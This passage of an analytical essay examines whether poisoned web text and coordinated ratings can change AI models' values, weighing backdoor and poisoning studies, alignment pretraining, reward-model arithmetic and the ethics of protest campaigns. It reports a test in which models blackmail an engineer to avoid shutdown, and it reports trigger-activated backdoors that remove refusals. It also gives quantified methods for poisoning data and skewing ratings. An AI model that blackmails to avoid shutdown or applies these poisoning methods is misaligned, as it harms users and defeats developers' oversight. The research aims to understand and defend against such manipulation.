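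Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) · ∑ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th token given those before it. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones. The backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

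The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The result fits Hardt and colleagues' theory of planted signals, which holds that a signal has no competition if nobody else uses it. The theory's ideal learner would need only one poisoned document, while these models needed somewhere between 100 and 250.

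The models wrote normally unless the trigger appeared, so the experiment did not reduce their general quality or alter their values. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model made by Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. A model's refusals are part of its values, but this model still refused the same requests when the trigger was missing, and it did about as well as before on general tests.

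Poison Fountain can't rely on these results because its documents share no trigger. Their errors are spread over many subjects, so 250 documents might contain 250 different mistakes, each competing with the many correct facts and working code samples that other people have published. A protester could instead plant a secret phrase that makes a model print a slogan, but only people who typed the phrase would see the slogan.

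Souly's team also did not show that its backdoors would survive in a finished chatbot. In another test, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German grew weaker as the team continued training on clean data. The researchers did not test realistic post-training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a later study in which a backdoor survived clean post-training in models of up to four billion weights. But the researchers in that study poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, about 600 times the share that 250 documents represented for Souly's largest models.

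### Can text shift a model's values?

The best evidence that training text can shift a model's values comes from researchers trying to improve models. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some models' training text included about 1 per cent artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. One choice was whether to make its successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own.

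A model trained on ordinary web text chose the action the researchers considered misaligned, such as acting in secret, 45 per cent of the time. A model also trained on documents about AI systems behaving well did so 9 per cent of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. The difference remained after post-training, with rates of 34 and 9 per cent when the researchers asked both models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

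This looks like a real but limited change in values. The models were small, the team trained only one of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tests of general personality traits such as extraversion showed little difference.

The results are less encouraging for people who want to make models behave worse. The same quantity of documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the share of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 per cent, and had no effect on questions without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one.

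The quantities of text were also far beyond what most campaigns could produce. One per cent of the training text was about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly seven million documents of the average length the team generated. Adding documents only in the last tenth of training achieved most of the benefit with about 500 million tokens, or nearly 700,000 documents. But only the developer can choose when a document is used in training, so people who publish on the web can't target that last tenth.

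Anthropic has used this advantage on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. The company's researchers suspected that models misbehaved partly because they treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction usually does. So the researchers had a model write stories about AI systems that behaved admirably, and trained other models on those stories.

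Training on 14 million tokens of the stories significantly reduced misconduct in this and similar tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. When the researchers combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution in a larger training set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories whose characters handled criticism calmly or set healthy boundaries, often in ordinary conversations, reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has applied its techniques to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5.

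Text has therefore helped change the values of released models, but the developer chose the text and when to train on it. Kutasov's team isn't sure why the stories worked. The ones about mental health may have mattered in particular, or any stories about kind AI systems might have had the same effect.

Advocates outside the large companies have tried to train a value of their own choice into a model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, an organisation that wants AI systems to care about animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 artificial documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. The model then scored 77 per cent on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on questions and answers. The model trained on documents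 also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents hadn't covered.

The comparison favoured the documents, which gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the models further on unrelated instructions, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples. In Tice's study, the effect persisted through post-training on more than two million conversations, but those models had been trained on millions of documents about AI behaviour. A few thousand documents may shift a value only temporarily.

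### Stories for future models

Some people have set out to supply stories about well-behaved AI. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook worried that models learn how AI behaves from fiction in which it betrays people. Silverbook guessed that training sets contain about 700 million words of fiction about badly behaved AI and 300 million about well-behaved AI. At a few dollars for an AI-written novel of 100,000 words, doubling the amount of fiction about well-behaved AI would cost about $7,000. The project received a $5,000 grant in 2025.

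Silverbook didn't expect this to solve the problem, writing that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed". But it was cheap enough to try. The first progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, announced 5,000 AI-written novels, many of them based on old plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion that doesn't turn evil. Silverbook published the novels as a dataset and invited researchers at AI labs to experiment with them, so he no longer had to wait for a crawler to find them.

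Tice and colleagues tested more than 5,000 novels of this kind and got poor results. Documents about specific dilemmas reduced misaligned choices far more than the novels did. The researchers suggest this is because novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, or because models of this size can't apply the lessons of an adventure story to a decision about their own successor. The dilemma documents also had an advantage because they resembled the test questions much more closely.

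Silverbook's next collection contained 40,000 shorter stories about benevolent angelic beings. The idea was to avoid existing stories about bad AI by telling a model that it was one of these beings. *Special Persona Training*, the second report, calls the results mildly positive. However, the model trained on the stories had most other writing about AI filtered out of its data, and Tice's team compared it with a model trained on unfiltered web text. Since that filtering alone had helped in the main experiment, it is hard to tell how much the stories added. Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction and now thinks dense, repetitive statements work better.

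Anthropic's stories did better, perhaps because they gave the character's reasons for acting well, or because Anthropic used larger models and trained them on the stories late in training. Nobody has compared the two collections on the same model.

The campaign for animals is more openly collective. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* invites anyone to type an idea into a website, which generates an essay or story about AI systems protecting animals or other sentient beings. The organisers, who include Brazilek and Tidmarsh's group, offer $5,000 in prizes. They plan to give the best pieces directly to AI labs as training material, and say they want the process to be transparent. This is very different from hiding text for crawlers to collect, because a lab can decline the pieces.

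The prizes go to the pieces that most strongly activate patterns linked to compassion inside Llama 3.1 8B, as scored automatically. A high score doesn't show that a text would make another model more compassionate. The call names no lab that has agreed to use the material.

### Effects on released models

There is no confirmed case of a campaign, hostile or friendly, changing what a released model learned in training. The successes people have noticed came from live search, as when DuckDuckGo falsely reported Donald Trump's death. Wilkowski gives another example, a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, were still describing him in February 2026.

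The clearest public example of web text changing a commercial model through training happened by accident. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's testing. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which they falsely told a model that a chicken company called Jones Foods was involved in its training and that it should play down concerns about animal welfare. The transcripts ended up in Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. When a tester used the experiment's format to ask an early version of Opus 4 "How are you?", it generated a reminder to prioritise Jones Foods' interests, then a polite answer.

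Anthropic trained the model on better answers to the same prompts, which removed most of the problem. After several small experiments, the company judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly. So 150,000 documents in a distinctive format gave the model a false belief about its situation but did not noticeably change its values. The false belief appeared mostly when a prompt resembled the experiment. Anthropic now puts machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training.

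A deliberate campaign could have had an effect that nobody has reported. Poison Fountain is only a year old, and many models in use today may have trained mostly on text from before it launched. Outsiders also can't train a commercial model twice, with and without the poisoned pages, to see the difference. If Poison Fountain caused a model to make slightly more programming mistakes, users couldn't trace them to it. But damage too slight to notice wouldn't slow AI development.

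## Can coordinated ratings change a model's values?

Ratings can shape a model's values more directly than web pages can, and some models are trained on ratings from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to answers, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped make GPT-4o flatter people. No group is known to have deliberately changed a released model's values this way, but the mathematics of reward models and several experiments on small models give some idea of what it would take.

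### How votes become scores

Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, *s*, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95 per cent. Training a reward model means finding the scores that best fit people's votes. When people have compared the same two answers many times, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

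Suppose people have compared a blunt answer with a flattering one 10,000 times and split evenly, so the gap is 0. A group then adds 1,000 votes for the blunt answer, which now leads 6,000 to 5,000. The gap becomes ln(6,000/5,000), or about 0.18. With only 100 earlier ratings, the same 1,000 votes would put the blunt answer ahead 1,050 to 50, a gap of about 3.0.

| Earlier ratings, split evenly | Gap after 1,000 votes for the blunt answer | Chance that a rater prefers the blunt answer |
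|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 50.05 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 55 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 75 per cent |
| 100 | 3.0 | 95 per cent |

Ratings, like other kinds of data, are easiest to shift on subjects that few people rate. A thousand residents of the valley could dominate the ratings of answers about their dam but would barely affect how much a model flatters people. In practice, the effects are not confined to one subject, because reward models also apply what they learn from ratings on one subject to similar answers on others.

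The opinions of the other raters matter as much as their number. If 7,000 of the first 10,000 had preferred flattery, the group would need 4,000 votes to tie the vote. But many raters may have no firm opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If the other raters are close to guessing, a group that always votes the same way can change the result with very few votes.

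Reinforcement learning turns a gap in scores into a change in what the model writes, but it usually penalises the model for moving away from the version it started as. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. If this training reached its ideal end point, it would multiply the odds of a blunt answer over a flattering one by exp(gap/β). With a gap of 0.18, a model that began with even odds would choose the blunt answer about 55 per cent of the time if β were 1, and about 86 per cent of the time if β were 0.1. The developer's choice of β therefore determines whether the same 1,000 votes have a slight or a large effect.

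In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training on everyone's pooled ratings has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that person's choice. This gives a simpler way to estimate a group's influence. The group in the first example supplied 1,000 of 11,000 ratings, so it would in effect decide about 9 per cent of the answers. The proof assumes that raters see the same mix of questions as the finished model, and that the model varies its answers in proportion to the votes. A low β violates the second assumption because it exaggerates small leads.

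### Experiments with planted ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much one ordinary user could change a model. Their simulated user could write prompts and rate the answers but had no other access to the model. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 rated examples. The user supplied 200 of these, which favoured a false claim, such as that an invented animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. When the model had to choose between the claim and the truth, it picked the claim 5 per cent of the time before training and 51 to 65 per cent of the time afterwards, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

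The number of planted ratings mattered much more than their share, as it did for the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked a false financial news story 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without the planted ones. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the ordinary ratings concerned other matters and did little to counteract the planted ones. Like the group in the last row of the table, the user had almost no competition.

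The effect was far weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40 per cent of them planted, it returned to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, only 16 per cent of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, as 60 per cent of the model's programs skipped a standard security check after 200 planted ratings. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

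If they are right, ratings may work better for campaigns about values than for campaigns about facts. A model can already write both blunt and flattering answers, so raters only have to change how often it produces each. But Hillel's team tested only facts and coding habits, not values. It also used small open models, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test, such as a limit on each account's influence, which would probably stop one person from supplying hundreds of similar ratings.

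An older experiment tested something closer to values. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model speak well or badly of Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They added 3,500 comparisons favouring such answers to a public dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (1 per cent), and 2,000 to another public dataset of 44,000 (almost 5 per cent). The reward model had three billion weights and the language model 11 billion.

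The researchers counted an attempt as successful if, after three rounds of training, at least 10 per cent of the model's answers mentioned the subject in the intended tone and that share had risen as training went on. By this standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, at least 95 per cent of the final model's answers praised the subject. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in 3 per cent of answers or fewer. The reward models judged ordinary comparisons as accurately as before, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would not have noticed the manipulation.

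A model that praises refugees in nearly every answer, even when the question has nothing to do with them, has learned a verbal habit, but the experiment didn't test whether it would also give refugees more weight in a decision. A developer would also notice such a habit very easily. Baumgärtner's team had much more power than raters do, because it wrote the planted answers itself and also put them among the examples the model learned to imitate. When an untouched reward model chose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the subject until most of the answers did. People who can only vote on answers that a model has already written would probably achieve less.

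### What ratings do to values in newer training

Ratings come after supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model imitates example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that this earlier step sets most of a model's values. They trained four open models, with three to eight billion weights, and paused training repeatedly to ask them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as abortion and immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral.

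Training Llama 3 3B on mostly neutral example answers from real ChatGPT conversations made its own answers on immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral. Most of that change happened in the first tenth of training. A second collection of examples, designed to teach models to follow instructions, made the same model more likely to support immigration. The people who assembled these collections wanted to make models more useful, and any political effect was incidental.

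Training on two widely used sets of preference data changed models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which fits most of their results, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 to 27 percentage points under two of the three training methods. They say the effect was generally small because the preferred and rejected answers in most comparisons took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. The ratings therefore contained little information about values.

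They then wrote their own comparisons, in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The result depended heavily on the training method. PPO, which uses a reward model and penalises the language model for changing too much, barely changed the model's values. DPO, which trains the model directly on the comparisons, raised its support for immigration by about 53 percentage points when the comparisons favoured support. When they favoured opposition, which the model had rarely expressed before, the model moved only part of the way towards it.

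This experiment is good evidence that ratings can change a model's position on an issue. But all its comparisons on a given topic favoured the same side, whereas a real group would be competing with other raters. The group would also have to wait for the chatbot to produce two answers that express different values, because users don't choose which answers they compare. The training and the test covered the same 11 topics, so the results don't show whether a model that had learned to oppose immigration would also change its view of poverty.

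Studies from 2026 support parts of this account. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared the released versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly in safety-related tests, so the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning takes place, had added little to those properties. This is the best evidence here from large commercial models, although other companies may train theirs differently.

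Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tried to make open models abandon their refusals whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Corrupting 5 per cent of a reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. It often worked when the researchers had also corrupted the example answers, even though later training on clean comparisons had seemed to remove the effect of those answers. With DPO, corrupting 2 per cent of the comparisons was enough on its own, at least in the smallest model. Users can normally influence only the ratings, but paid workers may both write example answers and rate other answers, so they could in principle affect both.

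Developers also decide which ratings to use and how. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that a chatbot team built a model to predict users' thumbs-up clicks but found it unsuitable as a direct training target. Users seldom approved of a clarifying question but did reward the full answer that came later, so the clicks favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, which encouraged flattery. The team now uses the clicks only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

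Ratings still have some influence in such a system, because the ranking determines which answers count as good. They have none in training that relies entirely on fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, because, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, there are no preference labels to corrupt. But no fixed rule can settle how frank a model should be with someone who is grieving, so developers still need human ratings or a written set of principles for questions of value.

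### Sincere votes and strategic ones

People who coordinate their ratings can vote sincerely, or they can vote strategically, misreporting their preferences to get a result they like better.

Suppose five people rank a neutral, a flattering and a blunt answer, with two points for each first place and one for each second. Three of them prefer the neutral answer, then the flattering one, then the blunt one. The other two prefer the flattering answer, then the neutral one, then the blunt one. If everyone ranks honestly, the neutral answer wins by eight points to seven. But if the two who prefer the flattering answer rank the neutral one last, below the blunt answer they actually like least, the neutral answer gets only six points and the flattering one wins with seven.

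This way of counting is called the Borda count, and standard training on human ratings implicitly uses something like it. In practice, the two people would choose the blunt answer over the neutral one whenever they saw both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that raters have a reason to act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their ratings.

Changing how ratings are counted can't remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, under any rule that picks one winner from three or more options, someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. This holds as long as every option can win, voters may rank the options in any order, and no single voter always gets their way. With only two options, a majority vote avoids the problem, because nobody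 gains by voting for the option they like less. But a reward model has to score far more than two possible answers, so asking raters to compare two at a time doesn't avoid the theorem.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise or whether voters can recognise them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that people have less reason to vote strategically when they don't know how others will vote or which rule applies. Chatbot users don't know either of these things, but the researchers warn against relying on their ignorance, just as security experts warn against relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

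The Bradley–Terry formula also lets people exaggerate how much they care, because it infers a weaker preference from less consistent choices. Someone who slightly prefers blunt answers might choose them 60 times in 100, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. If the same person chose them 99 times in 100, the gap would be about 4.6, as if their preference were more than ten times as strong. A campaigner can do this by voting the same way every time, without understanding any mathematics. A developer who discarded inconsistent raters to improve its data would keep the campaigners, because their votes are consistent.

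### The mean and the median

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preference. Such rules exist for some narrower questions, including how far a model should go along a single scale.

Suppose five people rate how frank a model should be from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 4. If the person who wants 6 says 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8, which is closer to what they want, but the median stays at 4. They could move the median only by answering below 4, which would lower it further from 6. Conitzer and colleagues explain that misreporting never helps when the median is used, as long as each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number.

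Exaggerating also doesn't help a group whose members all want to move the median the same way. If the people who wanted 5 and 6 both said 10, the median would still be 4. To raise it, they would have to persuade someone on the other side or recruit more people who agree with them. However, fake supporters move the median just as real ones do. If the person who wanted 6 opened two more accounts and voted 6 with each, the median would rise to 5. Preventing this requires a different property, which Conitzer and colleagues call false-name-proofness.

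The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which can be unfair. If three people with little at stake say 4 and two people whose lives depend on the matter say 10, the median is 4, while the mean is 6.4. Giving more weight to people who feel strongly would help the second group if everyone were honest, but would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

### What resistance to manipulation costs

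*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off in a mathematical model of training. Each rater has their own reward function, which gives a weight to each feature of an answer. The developer wants the AI model's behaviour to give raters the highest average reward.

One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call frankness and warmth. The first rater cares only about frankness and the second only about warmth. One answer scores ½ for each feature. The other scores ¾ for frankness and 0 for warmth. If both raters are honest, the first answer wins, because its total value to them is 1 and the other's is ¾. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like frankness, the first answer's apparent total falls to ½, so the second wins. The first rater's real reward rises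 from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with more raters and features, a single strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case under one existing method. The rater can do this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Complete protection against strategic rating can greatly reduce the average reward. Without further assumptions, a fully strategyproof method with *k* raters can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, or 1 per cent with 100 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method has to behave like a rule that always follows the same rater's preferences or always chooses between the same two answers. In the first case everyone else may hate the result, and in the second both answers may be useless. These are worst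 cases, and a developer whose raters mostly agreed would lose much less.

The paper therefore proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the pessimistic median. It estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that scores best when each is judged by the least favourable weights within those margins. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each rater has made, so quadrupling the comparisons per rater about halves it. For this limit to hold, the examples must cover the whole range of ways the model might behave, since a lie could push it towards any of them.

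The method's loss of average reward grows roughly as √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). More raters (*k*) make the first term smaller but the second larger, unless each rater also makes many more comparisons. A few hundred paid raters might manage this if each judged thousands of answers. The method is poorly suited to chatbot users, because millions of them may each rate only a handful of answers. The developer would also need to know which ratings came from the same person, and Anthropic, for example, removes the link between feedback and the user's account.

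The guarantees also depend on the model being able to vary each feature independently, for example by becoming warmer without becoming less frank. GPT-4o's flattery suggests this is hard in practice. The guarantees only cover one rater who lies while the others' reports stay the same, so they don't directly apply to a group that coordinates its votes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic. In their theoretical model, ordinary training on pooled ratings is strategyproof if every rater always chooses the answer they prefer, because raters then already vote at full strength and can't exaggerate. This is consistent with Kleine Buening's result because Wojtowicz's team assumes an AI model that gives each answer in proportion to its votes, while the method in the two-rater example always picks the answer with the highest total.

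Sharing out the answers also has a drawback, because in the worst case it can give people almost none of the benefit of the best compromise. Wojtowicz's team found a much smaller loss in four sets of real choices, about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The worst case arises when a few people care a great deal about something and most others slightly prefer the opposite, which is roughly the position of the families who would lose their homes to the dam. A developer could protect them by limiting how much anyone may lose. But it would have to rely on people's own reports of how much they stood to lose, which would again give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

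## Where input ends and poisoning begins

A family that exaggerates how much it would lose to the dam gives a developer false data, and so does Poison Fountain. Few people would judge the two alike, but the usual definition of data poisoning covers both. It depends only on what the developer intends a model to learn, and a developer wants a model to learn neither exaggerated losses nor broken code.

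People who argue about these campaigns therefore use other tests. They ask whether a contribution is sincere, whether the group coordinates openly, and whether each member counts only once. They also ask whether the data is the contributor's own, whether the developer invited it or took it, who bears the harm, and whether the group could have used another channel. Each test has a good argument behind it but gives bad answers in some cases.

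### Sincerity and openness

The obvious test for a rating is whether it reflects the rater's sincere opinion. A group that agrees to mark down condescending answers gives the developer accurate information, as long as its members find those answers condescending. Sincere ratings can still express terrible opinions, and a developer can object to them, but not on the grounds that the data is false.

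The test would rule out image cloaking if it applied to everything. Glaze works by making a model learn a false version of an artist's style, so an artist who uses it is insincere towards the developer. But she never offered the developer any information. People owe honest answers when they have agreed to answer a question, or when someone reasonably relies on what they say, and neither applies to an artist whose pictures a company copies without asking. The test is also stricter than the one most people apply to elections, where voters often back their second choice to keep out their third without being accused of fraud.

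Other people can respond to a campaign that is run openly. The developer can question its organisers, allow for it when weighing ratings, or decide that it is right, and opponents can organise a reply. Nobody can respond in these ways to a network of websites that hides its connection to a government.

But openness is much riskier for some people than for others. Paid raters who announce that they are organising may lose their jobs before they achieve anything, and two GlobalLogic raters alleged unfair dismissal during such a dispute. If only open coordination were legitimate, workers like them would have no legitimate way to begin. As a compromise, a campaign could publish its aims, instructions and funding without naming its members, much as many countries make parties declare their funding but let voters keep their ballots secret. That would suit a trade union or a fan club, but not a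 few frightened labellers with nobody outside the company to speak for them.

### Real people, scripted messages

Counting each person once stops someone with a thousand accounts from outvoting nine hundred honest people. The rule makes sense for ratings but much less sense for web text, where someone who has studied a river for thirty years ought to contribute more than someone who has never seen it.

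A group can also satisfy the rule and still mislead people about itself. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call one way of doing this "cyborg propaganda". They imagine a political campaign's app that sends 5,000 users an instruction and a different AI-written post for each, in that user's own style. Each user approves the post with two taps. Every account belongs to a real person, but readers think thousands of people have reached the same opinion independently. Companies already sell tools for this. One platform, LogiVote, writes unique comments for people to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

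Kunst and colleagues take seriously the case for these tools. Local activists who oppose a company may have no chance of being heard over its advertising unless they pool their efforts. An app can help people who hold a view but struggle to put it into words. In a dictatorship, thousands of people who post at the same moment are harder to punish than one person who posts first.

Their main objection is that the audience doesn't know where the message comes from. They worry less that a machine wrote it. This seems right. People who sign a petition also endorse somebody else's words, but everyone can see that it is a petition.

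Kunst and colleagues set four conditions for the defence to be credible. First, poor groups must be able to use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must also be able to, second, find out who is behind the instructions and who pays, and third, change the text substantially. Fourth, the operator must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. Kunst and colleagues conclude that the commercial systems fail all four, though their evidence comes largely from marketing material, leaked documents and journalism.

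The equal-access condition is a reasonable aim for public policy but a poor test of a single campaign. The valley's residents do nothing wrong by using an app that another village can't afford. The other conditions transfer fairly well to AI training. A thumbs rating has no text to edit, so the equivalent of being free to edit is being free to press either button. An app leaves its members that freedom if it asks them for honest ratings of answers about dams. If it tells them which button to press, the developer receives several thousand copies of the organiser's opinion instead of the members' own opinions.

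Scripted posts could also end up in pretraining data. Developers commonly remove duplicate pages, which would eliminate most copies of a slogan but might miss a thousand paraphrases of it. Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 0.001 per cent of a medical training set with false medical claims made a model's answers measurably more harmful. There is much less evidence that scattered posts can change a model's political values.

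### Whose data it is, and who gets hurt

Artists and data strikers can both say the data is theirs. Ownership is a strong reason to let people withhold or alter their data, but it doesn't entitle them to deceive readers, as someone would by publishing a made-up cancer cure on their own website. Relying on ownership can also exclude people with a good claim to be heard, such as paid raters, who usually have no rights over their ratings but may know better than anyone what is wrong with a model.

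How the developer got the data matters too. Shawn Shan told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that artists can't stop a big company from taking their data, but that taking it will damage the company's model. It is hard to feel sorry for such a company, but poisoned pages can also end up in public archives that researchers use.

Inviting people to supply data creates a duty of honesty that collecting it without asking does not. Someone who accepts money to label pictures, or presses a button that asks for their opinion, knows that the developer will rely on the answer. But an invitation doesn't make every response acceptable. For example, Microsoft invited the public to talk to its chatbot Tay, and some users got it to post racist messages.

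Harm to outsiders comes closest to working as a single test. It explains why r/poisonai's false stories are worse than Glaze, and why a secret campaign to plant medical errors would be worse than either. Yet a successful data strike also harms outsiders, since everyone who uses the model gets a weaker one. People accept that railway strikes strand passengers, because the workers are only withdrawing labour they were free to withdraw, but they would not accept workers altering the signals. The test therefore depends on a further judgement about which harms are wrongful. It is also hard to apply to values, because any change to a model's values will look like harm to people who preferred the old ones.

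Whether a group had another way to influence the developer matters only if its conduct needs an excuse. Nobody has to exhaust the alternatives before giving an honest rating. When conduct does need an excuse, an alternative should count only if it has some chance of changing the decision. Otherwise, a developer could open a feedback form that nobody reads and declare all protest illegitimate.

### Six cases

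| | Sincere? | Open? | One voice each? | Own data? | Invited or taken? | Who bears the harm? | Other channel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Withheld | Company and users | Not needed |
| Cloaked art | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly taken | Mostly the copier | Few |
| Open campaign of sincere ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invited | Users who disagree | Not needed |
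| Labellers who mislabel on purpose | No | No | No | No | Invited and paid for | Users and company | Strike, at a cost |
| Poison Fountain | No | Aims only | No | Partly | Mostly taken | Users and company | Yes |
| Covert state network | No | No | No | Partly | Left out for the taking | Users | Many |

The tests don't all apply to the same kind of claim, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. Some groups want a say in how a model treats everyone. They should tell other people honestly what their members think and how many members they have, so sincerity, openness and equal counting matter a great deal. Other groups only want to keep their own work or behaviour out of a model. They aren't claiming to speak for anyone and needn't be sincere, as long as the data is theirs and the damage only affects whoever took it.

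Data strikes and Glaze are both refusals of this kind. Nightshade is only partly one, because it also affects people who never used the artist's work, and the developer's failure to ask permission doesn't fully justify affecting them.

The rating campaign makes the other kind of claim and meets the requirements for it. Users who disagree can submit ratings too, and the developer knows enough about the campaign to decide how much weight to give it. If the organisers hid their funding or told members to exaggerate, the campaign would be much more like cyborg propaganda.

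Labellers who deliberately mislabel data are the hardest case because they have real grievances and little power. But they also deceive someone who is paying for an honest judgement, and the people harmed may be patients or drivers who have never heard of them. A strike would be better, even though it costs them income. The exception is when a client orders false labels, for instance to hide a massacre, because a labeller who disobeys is then supplying accurate data, like the dissident who gets truthful accounts past a developer's filter.

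Poison Fountain is meant to affect everyone's models, so it can't claim the leeway given to refusal. It supplies falsehoods, and one service can produce as many as its supporters' websites will carry. A covert state network has even less excuse, because governments can speak openly through embassies, broadcasters and official websites. Government control alone doesn't make such a network wrong. A state broadcaster that publishes under its own name may be putting out propaganda, but a developer can identify the source and decide what to do with it.

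### Strikes, slowdowns and sabotage

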